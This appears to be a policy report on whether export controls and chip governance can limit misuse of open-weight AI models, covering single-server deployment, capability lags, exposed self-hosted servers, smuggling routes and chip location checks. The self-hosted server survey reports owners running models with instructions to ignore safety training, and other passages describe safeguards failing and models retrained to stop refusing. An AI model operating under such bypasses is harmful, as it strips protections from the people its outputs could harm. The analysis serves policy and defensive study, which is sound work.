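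### A trillion-parameter model on one server

Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of its Large 4 model on 29 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports. Training it took 3,800 Nvidia accelerators, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026). Mistral gives the size as one trillion parameters. Taking 1.05 trillion, to allow for rounding, and storing each parameter in 4 bits gives:

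1.05 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 525 GB.

Eight accelerators with 80 GB each, such as H100s, fit in one server and have 640 GB of memory in total. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, a form of rounding called quantization, normally reduces quality slightly. Common 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, which bring the average to about 4.5 bits per parameter. The weights then take up about 590 GB, which leaves 50 GB for working data and users' conversations. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have far more memory without a higher TPP.

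The eight H100s have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule begins to restrict data centres that serve Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence to send even one of these chips to China. But a company in Germany or Japan can buy the server, which draws only about ten kilowatts, as ordinary office equipment.

DeepSeek's figures for February 2025 work out to about 8,600 tokens a second for each eight-chip server, which gives an idea of what this server could do. At that rate, it could serve about 430 users at once with 20 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read. It could instead run about 170 agents, copies of the model that work through tasks on their own, at 50 tokens a second each.

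A single server running Large 4 would probably achieve a lower rate than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek had a smaller model, spread it over many linked servers to use them efficiently, and had more memory free for conversations. Even at a quarter of DeepSeek's rate, though, the server could support about 100 users or 40 agents, enough for a small company or a criminal group.

### Nobody between the model and its user

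Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server is both the provider and the user, so a provider's checks happen only if that person chooses to apply them. The developer can't recall the model.

Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. That figure describes the weights as published, before anyone retrains them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested other recent open models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards largely failed to impede the tests.

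Running a model privately also has legitimate uses. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and researchers can study a model that no company can change or withdraw. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the site where Mistral posted its weights, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can stop many more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals. Both may be right, since a well-staffed technology company can start using a new defensive tool much sooner than a hospital.

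### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If the best models are all closed, their providers' checks still cover the most dangerous capabilities until an open model catches up. Researchers measure this delay as the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one.

Using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. In October 2025, it measured a lag of about three months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

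Any one model's score is quite uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5 (158.2), a closed model released the same week, though errors common to all models may account for some of that width. The number of months a gap in points represents also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is a fair average, but it can't predict exactly when an open model will match a given closed one.

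AISI measured only cyber skills, and tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the leaders when it came out. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on this test.

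AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks and can't always tell why a model stalled. The networks also had no active defenders. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

| Who measured | What they tested | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
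| AISI, 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291 cyber tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The Decoder reports the Lyptus Research figure, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the one for GLM-5.3. The groups used different tests, so the differences between the cyber figures don't show that the lag is growing. The lag could still grow. AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has recorded in two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and didn't claim that open models would repeat them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable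 open model at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

A model several months behind can still do damage. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices.

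### Gaming cards and workstations

Much smaller models run on hardware that shops sell to anyone. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, against 75% for OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Developers of small models may tune them to do well on such benchmarks, so Epoch AI warns that they may lag further behind closed models in everyday use. Epoch AI lists no newer measurement of this kind among its findings on open-weight models, and the lag could have changed considerably since then.

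The RTX 5090 graphics card costs about $2,000, against more than $25,000 for an H100, and moves data to and from memory at up to 1,800 gigabytes per second, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026). CodeSOTA, a site that matches models to hardware, estimates that the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, take up 26.3 GB at 6 bits each, which fits in the card's 32 GB of memory. The model uses about 3 billion parameters, or 2.25 GB, for each token, so the card could in theory read them 800 times a second, producing one token each time. Real speeds are lower, but a single user would hardly notice the difference.

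Some workstations can hold larger models because their graphics processor shares the computer's main memory. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 GB of memory, which it could read at about 820 GB per second. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, takes up about 118 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and the Mac could run it at no more than about 75 tokens per second. Epoch AI's index places a July 2025 version of that model level with GPT-5 mini, a smaller closed model from OpenAI. But the Mac would slow down badly with many users or long documents, because its processor is much weaker than an accelerator.

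US export rules cover some high-end gaming cards. The exemption for consumer chips ends at a TPP of 4,800, and Nvidia's published speeds put the RTX 5090 at about 6,700 and the older RTX 4090 at about 5,300. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Nvidia made a special card for China, the RTX 4090D, after the United States restricted the 4090. At about 4,700, the 4090D falls outside the two main entries for AI chips, as do most cheaper gaming cards and the Mac.

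The limit does little to prevent inference. The 4090D has the same 24 GB of memory as the 4090, enough for the weights of a 35-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The threshold applies to each chip separately, regardless of how many a buyer owns. In countries where shops may sell the faster cards freely, nobody checks what buyers do with them.

### A survey of self-hosted servers

No one can count the models that people run privately, but scans can find servers that their owners have left open to the internet. SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, and Censys, which scans the internet, looked for machines running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine unless the owner changes a setting. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 addresses in 130 countries that answered requests from the internet.

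Far fewer servers than that are in steady use. The scans found 36% of the addresses only once, while 13%, about 23,000, produced nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS also identifies about 5,000 capable servers that were available 87% of the time on average. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may count some machines more than once.

China had the largest share of addresses, a little over 30%, followed by the United States, Germany and France, according to The Hacker News (2026). In one of the study's classifications, the biggest cloud companies hosted 32% of the addresses, and telephone and home internet networks hosted another 32%. A cloud company knows who pays for a server and can shut it down. The researchers couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the addresses, depending on the method.

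Most of the models were small. The most common families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers. Formats of about 4 bits made up 72% of those observed, as expected from owners whose machines have little memory. On nearly half of the servers, the models were listed as able to call other software, so a stranger who reached one might be able to do more than generate text.

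At least 201 servers, about one in 900, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The true number could be higher, because the researchers saw only the instructions that servers disclosed and couldn't tell whether an owner had retrained the model. They also couldn't see what people used the servers for. Servers would not be counted at all if their owners kept Ollama's default setting, used other software or required a password, and anyone trying to hide would presumably do one of these.

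The total computing power is probably modest. If all 175,000 addresses had been separate machines with an RTX 5090, their combined power would have been about 74,000 H100e, roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips. The real total is probably far lower, given the double counting and the size of the models, although some of the cloud servers may have had stronger chips. The survey is better evidence of how widely people run their own models than of how much computing power they have.

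### Pooling machines over the internet

People can also combine scattered machines. If each machine runs its own complete copy of a small model, the owners can divide requests among the machines with almost no loss of speed, because each request needs only one machine and a slow connection adds only a short delay at the start. The pool can serve more people than a single machine could, but combining machines this way doesn't improve the answers.

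Running one large model across many machines is harder. Each machine holds some of the model's layers, and each token has to pass through every machine in order before the next token can begin. Each machine passes little data to the next, often tens of kilobytes, so the delay between machines matters more than bandwidth. About 20 machines with 32 GB cards could hold Large 4 at 4 bits. If each step between them took 50 milliseconds, the pool would produce one token a second for each user, and a 500-word answer would take about 11 minutes. A single server producing 50 tokens a second would take about 13 seconds.

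In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues described Petals, a system that pooled consumer graphics cards over the internet to run a 176-billion-parameter model at about one token a second. A pool can work on many users' requests at the same time, so its total output may be fairly high even though each user waits. A small model can also draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which saves some trips around the network. But home computers drop out without warning, and the machines that process a user's text may belong to strangers. An agent that has to produce millions of tokens would take weeks at one token a second, so a group with the money for a server would probably buy one.

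### What still takes a cluster

Unless someone steals the weights, people can use the strongest models only through a provider. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the top three models on Epoch's index in September 2026, and all three are closed.

The largest open models also no longer fit on a server with eight H100s. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, says Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 1,400 GB of memory, which takes three such servers. A single server with eight of the newer B300s, which have 288 GB each, could hold it. That server would have a TPP of about 430,000, still under 4% of the threshold.

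At DeepSeek's rate, the 94 servers that fit under 12 million TPP could run about 16,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. A million agents would need nearly 47,000 H100s, about 60 times the threshold, and an owner could hardly hide that many in an office. That many chips would also be hard to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold.

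But running a given number of agents takes less hardware than it used to. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Much of this gain may come from newer chips with faster memory, so someone with an old server would benefit less. If the trend continues, a data centre just under 12 million TPP will be able to run more agents each year without needing a licence, because TPP doesn't measure memory.

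## Why compliance in one country does not protect the others

Suppose that in early 2025 a company in Singapore, with no Chinese owner, ordered a server with eight H100s from an American manufacturer for delivery to Malaysia. The manufacturer needed no US licence. The server never entered Singapore, so customs officers there had nothing to inspect, and Malaysia required no import licence and didn't ask who would use the machine. A few months later the Singapore company sold the server to a trader in Hong Kong, who sold it to a dealer in Shenzhen. The dealer paid the import duty and sold it to a start-up, which now uses it to run an open-weight model retrained to stop refusing requests.

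The sale to Hong Kong violated US export law, and anyone who knowingly handled the server afterwards may have violated it too. But the manufacturer complied with US law, the Malaysian data centre with Malaysian law, and the dealer and the start-up with Chinese law. No one broke any other country's law, and no US official was in a position to see the violation of US law.

### What local law permits

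In China, the last part of this chain is ordinary business. OODA Loop, relaying a Financial Times investigation of July 2025, cites lawyers who say that companies may receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips in China as long as they pay the border tariffs. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that a Washington Post correspondent visited Huaqiangbei, an electronics market in Shenzhen, and after some conversation got a quote of about $3 million for a server with eight B300s. The seller said he got his chips from Hong Kong and apparently didn't know where they had been before. Another seller said he had customers from Russia and Iran, so the Chinese market also supplies other countries that US rules are meant to cut off.

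Chinese law does set some limits. Evading the import duty is illegal, and the government can tell companies what not to buy. In September 2025 the internet regulator told the country's biggest technology companies to cancel their orders for one Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Several had planned to order tens of thousands. But such instructions don't make it a crime for a dealer in Shenzhen to sell a server.

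Singapore controls trade in sensitive goods under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which follows controls that many states have agreed on, including those of the UN Security Council. The US chip rules are unilateral. In February 2025 a minister told Parliament that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports. In November 2026, hours after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," although he also didn't want companies to use Singapore to get around them. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* also reports that the two governments are working on a way for the United States to enforce its controls there itself.

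Singapore would struggle to enforce the US rules even if it wanted to. In 2025 Nvidia billed about 22% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips were for use there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Global companies often centralise their billing in Singapore and have the goods sent elsewhere. The government says it knows exactly where in Singapore the 1% are, but it knows much less about the rest.

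Singapore's fraud law can still apply to these sales, because lying to a supplier to obtain goods is an offence whatever the goods are. Prosecutors rely on this in the server cases they have brought since 2025. Fraud law is a useful but partial substitute for export control. Prosecutors need to show that a false statement deceived someone, which gets complicated if the supplier's own staff were part of the scheme. A buyer who makes no promise about where the servers will go has not lied. The evidence is also often abroad. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said in late November that Singapore needs other countries to provide it, "because we can't do investigations in other countries" (The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026)).

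Malaysian law regulated the chips even less. Most data-centre companies in Malaysia could buy them without a US licence until November 2026, and Malaysia itself requires no licence to import them. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American chips out of the country, so the sale to Hong Kong in the example would now break Malaysian law as well. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* notes that data centres still don't have to disclose their end users.

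An export permit is hard to enforce without a record of imports. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December that his officials "do not even know who is importing these chips" and that he had asked Washington for a list of buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Three weeks earlier, he had said he had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he said he "cannot see what law" would apply if a company buys the chips for its own data centres. His ministry later clarified that it had not cleared Megaspeed.

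Some dealers advertise the whole supply route. WireScreen, a research firm, found a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan offering 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips on a Russian-language Telegram channel. The reseller said the servers were in Malaysia and would travel through Hong Kong to Russia. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) stresses that WireScreen could not confirm that any restricted chip had shipped. The advertisement is weak evidence that the servers exist, but the reseller evidently saw little danger in publishing the route.

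### How harm gets past a national rule

A country can enforce its own rules perfectly and still fail to protect itself, and this can happen in four quite different ways.

Activity restricted in one country can move to another. After the United States stopped Chinese companies from importing advanced chips, many reportedly leased computing power in South-East Asia (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026)). People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. At about ten kilowatts for each eight-chip server, that half could power more than 500,000 H100s, which is close to King's lower bound for all the computing China rents abroad. The true number of accelerators must be lower, because cooling uses some of the power and some of the buildings host ordinary shopping and social media services. The November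 rule may now push these customers elsewhere. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect Malaysian operators to turn to American clients, and think some cloud providers will buy from several chip suppliers to depend less on any one.

Harm can also cross a border without anyone moving. If a criminal group in one country uses an open-weight model to break into a hospital's network in another, the hospital's government can't prevent the attack by regulating its own AI companies more strictly, because the group isn't one of their customers. The same would be true if a model gave someone abroad useful help with a biological weapon.

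Suppliers without safety checks can take customers from suppliers that have them. A cloud provider that asks who owns its customers, or a chatbot that refuses some requests, is less convenient than a competitor that doesn't. Nvidia makes its cloud partners collect some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. A partner that follows those terms has to turn away business that a provider that bought its chips elsewhere can accept. Most customers who leave will be honest ones who dislike paperwork or want privacy. But their money helps the unchecked supplier grow, and dishonest customers can use that supplier too.

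Fourth, an export rule can stop new shipments, but chips already delivered keep working for years. If a country had bought chips at a steady rate and each lasted five years, it would still have 60% of its current chips two years after a complete halt. This also applies to licensed sales. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee figures quoted in Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Many of those chips may never have arrived, given Beijing's own restrictions, but Washington can't get back the ones that did.

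These problems need different remedies. Matching rules in neighbouring countries would stop activity from moving there, but would not address chips already installed. If all suppliers had to check their customers, those that now skip the checks would lose their advantage, but a group with its own server would be unaffected.

### Leakage and the ban on Bitcoin mining

Economists call the first of these effects leakage, and it can be written as a ratio:

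leakage = activity that reappears abroad or underground ÷ activity that the rule suppresses

If a ban shuts down 100 machines, and 30 restart abroad and 20 restart in hidden sites at home, leakage is 50%. At 100% leakage, the ban has moved the activity without reducing it.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 is a good test because a large country suddenly banned computing that can run almost anywhere. Miners use machines to race to guess a number, and the first to guess it earns new bitcoins. Researchers measure the total guessing rate, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

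Mellor (2021), in *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, credited the crackdown with cutting China's share of mining from three-quarters to under half within weeks. But The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* (2022) puts China's share before the ban at about half, so most of that fall must have come earlier. The best later data are in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), based on reports from the pools in which miners combine their machines. Each month's world total in the table is the centre's hashrate for one country divided by that country's share. The Chinese figure for January 2021 is assumed to be half of the total.

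| Month | World (EH/s) | Reported in China | Reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 149 | About 75 | About 75 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30 | 106 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 |

Mining outside China roughly doubled in a year. Mining in the United States rose from 16 to 71 EH/s. Kazakhstan became a major centre within months, but power cuts then forced miners there to suspend work, and the government raised their taxes. Mining in China apparently fell to zero in July and August and then came back in one month.

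The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites that quickly. They think many Chinese miners never stopped, and at first used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. The table supports this, because the hashrate reported outside China fell by about 15 EH/s in the same month that China's reappeared. Some of the machines that seemed to have moved abroad that summer probably never left China.

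By January 2022, hidden mining in China came to about 40 of the original 75 EH/s, which alone is a leakage of just over 50%. Mining elsewhere had grown by about 73 EH/s, and leakage was complete if the ban caused about half of that growth. The ban's share is hard to know, because American mining had already grown by two-thirds in the first half of 2021 and much of the later growth might have happened anyway. Leakage was therefore between half and all of what the ban suppressed, and probably closer to all, since the world total passed its old peak within eight months.

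The hidden mining continued for years after the 2021 ban. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), which uses a different method, gives China 14.1% of the world's hashrate at the end of 2025, or about 145 EH/s. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) puts the share at 12% in spring 2026. The ban greatly reduced China's share, but that spring the country was still producing about one and a half times as many guesses per second as before the ban. Much of the increase comes from newer machines, which make more guesses with the same electricity. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) attributes the comeback to cheap power and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces.

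AI computing should leak less than Bitcoin mining did. Bitcoin's software pays out a fixed number of coins, about 900 a day in 2021, however many machines compete for them. When Chinese miners switched off, everyone else's share rose, which gave others a financial reason to replace them. AI has no such fixed payout. AI sites also cost far more to build, at $8 million to $15 million per megawatt, against roughly $700,000 to $1 million for mining, according to figures from the investment firm CoinShares in *Mining Faces AI Competition* (Frances, 2026). A site for 100,000 H100s, at roughly 130 megawatts, would cost $1 billion to $2 billion excluding chips, and it would be hard to move or hide. Miners can also tolerate interruptions, while most AI customers expect continuous service.

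Small AI deployments are much more like cryptocurrency mining than large ones are. A single server can go in an office or a workshop, and a private user may not mind if it's off for an hour. AI users can also avoid a country's rules by renting chips in another country without moving any hardware, which miners don't need to do.

A similar ratio for the US chip controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them, which nobody knows. If it would have bought a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, it would have had about 4 million. Epoch AI suggests that it legally imported or made about 1.2 million, which leaves a shortfall of 2.8 million. Smuggling and renting, at about 660,000 each, offset nearly half of that. This leakage rises to about three-quarters if China would have bought only 15% of the world's chips, and falls to about a third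 if it would have bought a quarter. Although these figures are rough, they make it unlikely that the controls achieved nothing or that they removed most of the computing power they targeted.

### Total effort and the weakest link

Whether leakage of 50% is a success or a failure depends on the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the reason in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, round island divided into wedges like a cake, where each owner builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. A flood comes in over the lowest wall, so everyone is only as safe as the least careful owner. He contrasted this with the usual case in economics, where everybody's contributions add up:

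total effort: protection = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: protection = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

If three countries make efforts of 9, 9 and 1, protection is 19 if it equals the sum of their efforts, but only 1 if it equals the lowest effort. If the two careful countries both go up to 10, the sum rises to 21, but the lowest effort is still 1. Raising the third country from 1 to 3 instead also brings the sum to 21, and it triples protection when protection equals the lowest effort.

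Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied this distinction to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Climate change is a total-effort problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so any country's cuts help. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it. The campaign wasn't over until health workers stopped the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977.

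Weakest-link problems are easier to solve in one way, because nobody gains by leaving the work to others. On Hirshleifer's island, an owner who builds a low wall gets flooded too, so everyone builds a good wall if they can all afford one and want to stay dry. The protection fails when an owner can't afford a good wall or doesn't mind being flooded. For smallpox, richer countries paid for much of the work in poorer ones. On AI chips, Malaysia's problem is closer to a lack of means, and a list of importers would help it. China doesn't share the aim of the American controls, so help would make no difference.

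### What a 90% cut achieves

The same supply of chips can be a total-effort problem for one harm and close to a weakest-link problem for another. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China. If a great enforcement effort removed 90% of them, 66,000 would remain.

Training one of the largest models might take 100,000 H100e in one place. The original supply would be enough for six such projects, but what remains after the 90% cut would not be enough for one. The cut would be nearly as effective if the original supply were at the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million H100e, because it would reduce the number of possible projects from 16 to one.

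Now suppose instead that each user needs eight H100e, the size of a server that can run a trillion-parameter model. The original supply allows 82,500 deployments, and after the cut there are still 8,250. Nearly all of them would belong to companies doing ordinary work. But if each has a small chance p of leading to a serious misuse over some period, such as a year, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one among N deployments is:

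1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that none of the N deployments involves serious misuse. Nobody has measured p. If p were 1 in 10,000, a value chosen for illustration, the chance of at least one serious misuse would be 99.97% before the cut and 56% after it.

| Assumed p | Chance of at least one misuse among 82,500 | Among 8,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.97% | 56% |
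| 1 in 100,000 | 56% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8% | 0.8% |

The cut is very useful if p is low but almost worthless if p is high. If p is 1 in 10,000, lowering the chance to 1% would require removing nearly 99.9% of deployments, leaving only about 100. This is close to Hirshleifer's weakest link, where everyone else's effort is wasted unless the last participant joins in, except that each server removed does lower the chance a little. With tens of thousands of servers, that reduction is barely noticeable.

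The expected number of misuses, by contrast, falls by 90% at 1 in 10,000, from 8.25 to 0.825. If each misuse does limited damage, such as a theft from one company, the total harm depends on how many misuses occur, and the cut prevents nine-tenths of it. The chance of at least one misuse is the right measure only when a single misuse would be a catastrophe.

Independence is a strong assumption, because misuses may have a common cause, such as the release of an open-weight model that is unusually good at attacking networks. If misuses tend to happen together, then for the same p it is less likely that any occur but more likely that many occur at once. The calculation also assumes that enforcement removes dangerous and harmless users in equal proportion. If smugglers with criminal customers are better at avoiding the police, p is higher among the remaining users, and the cut achieves less than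 the table indicates. Smugglers also replace what the police remove. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they moved 480,000 H100e in 2025 alone, a rate that would restore the 90% in about 15 months.

### The case for partial controls

Controls with gaps may still be useful. Their defenders rarely claim that the controls stop every chip. They want to make advanced computing too scarce and expensive for a rival to keep up, and by that measure they have a good case.

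Prices in China are the best evidence. In mid-2026 Chinese traders told the Financial Times that the price of a server with eight B300s had doubled from about 4 million yuan to over 8 million, or $1.1 million, while the United States was cracking down on smuggling routes. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, puts the American price at about $400,000. By November sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million or more. These are asking prices, some of them quoted to a stranger who walked into a market, and both heavy demand and short supply push prices up. But a seller can't charge five times the American price unless buyers have trouble finding the servers elsewhere.

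The price in China makes a large project far more expensive. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would take about 5,000 of these servers. At $550,000 each, the middle of the range that Tom's Hardware gives for the United States, they would cost $2.75 billion. At $3 million each they would cost $15 billion, if any group of dealers could supply so many. A buyer who needs one server pays an extra $2.5 million, which would stop a student and perhaps a small criminal group, but not a government or a large company. The higher price also affects only people who have to buy in China, so someone in Germany can still pay the ordinary price.

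A shortage of chips also limits how much a country can do with the models it already has. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival can run about ten times as many agents of the same quality, whether they are writing software, watching cameras or looking for weaknesses in foreign networks. Some chips can leak to the rival without reducing this advantage much, as long as the gap stays wide.

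Controls can also give defenders time, which is the best reply to the calculations about small deployments. A private server is only as dangerous as the models its owner can get. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and with fewer chips for training they will presumably publish each new generation later. Companies with closed models can use the delay to find and fix the weaknesses that the next open model could exploit. The delay is now about four to seven months. Nobody knows how much of it is due to the controls, and it is short for a hospital that updates its systems once a year. But a few months' warning makes some harms much easier to prevent.

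A large market can also impose its standards abroad without anyone's agreement. Companies around the world adopt EU rules because making a single product for all their customers is cheaper than making several, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". The United States has a similar influence through its chips. Nvidia's terms for its cloud partners apply in Malaysia, where no law requires similar terms. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and its associates, a Malaysian agency began telling data centres not to host or serve any of them, even though the listing has no force in Malaysian law.

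Bradford's argument depends on companies finding it too expensive to make different versions for different markets, but Nvidia has repeatedly found it worthwhile to design chips specially for China. A provider can likewise apply one country's safety checks only to that country's customers, which costs little in software. The effect Bradford describes is strongest while buyers have no good alternative to American chips, so it will weaken if Huawei can make enough accelerators to export.

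The argument for partial controls therefore applies to harms that require a lot of compute, such as training a model more capable than any now available, surveilling a whole population or giving an army a large lead in AI. It also applies to harms that add up, such as fraud, where fewer machines mean fewer victims. The opposing argument applies to harms that a small group could cause by succeeding once with a single server, above all the release of a dangerous pathogen. Neither a country's own compliance nor that of other countries protects it much from these harms while thousands of suitable machines remain beyond the reach of regulators.

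The computing power a cyberattack needs depends on its scale. A single server is enough to break into one badly defended hospital, and no realistic cut in the supply of chips would prevent that. Probing every hospital in a country in the same week takes far more computing power, so a shortage of chips would slow such an attack down.

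## Tracking chips and building checks into them

Malaysia's trade minister had to ask the US government who was importing American chips into Malaysia. A list of chip owners would provide that information. Stronger measures would build in checks that verify a chip's location, disable it without a current licence, or limit what its owner can run on it. Each of these would give a government more control over the chip after the sale, but also give the owner more reason to object or to buy something else.

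### Registers and inspections

A register would record who owns each chip and where it is. CNAS (2025) proposed a similar measure, a BIS rule requiring a notice whenever someone exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership. In the example of the server that went from Malaysia to Shenzhen, BIS would have had a record of the first delivery, and the company that sold the server on would have had to report the sale or break the notice rule too.

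Since owners can file false reports, somebody also has to visit. Inspectors don't need to look at every server if they choose at random. If a share f of the servers has gone, and the inspector asks to see n of them picked from the register, the chance of finding at least one missing is roughly:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the servers are gone, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If one in a hundred is gone, the chance is only 26%. Sampling therefore works well at a site that has lost much of its stock, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, but it will probably miss the sale of a few machines.

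It also fails if the inspector mistakes a replica, like those alleged in the same case, for a server. An inspector could avoid this by switching on each sampled machine and verifying its chips' identities electronically. Recent accelerators support this, and the same function makes remote checks possible.

### Location verification

*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides methods of locating a chip into those that rely on the chip's own report, its place in the network, and the delay of its replies. A satellite position reported by the device is easy to falsify, and satellite signals are weak inside buildings. A network address shows only where a connection seems to come from. Delay is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light.

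A delay-based check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. The chip can sign messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the secret.
2. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless.
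4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

The last step is a short calculation:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

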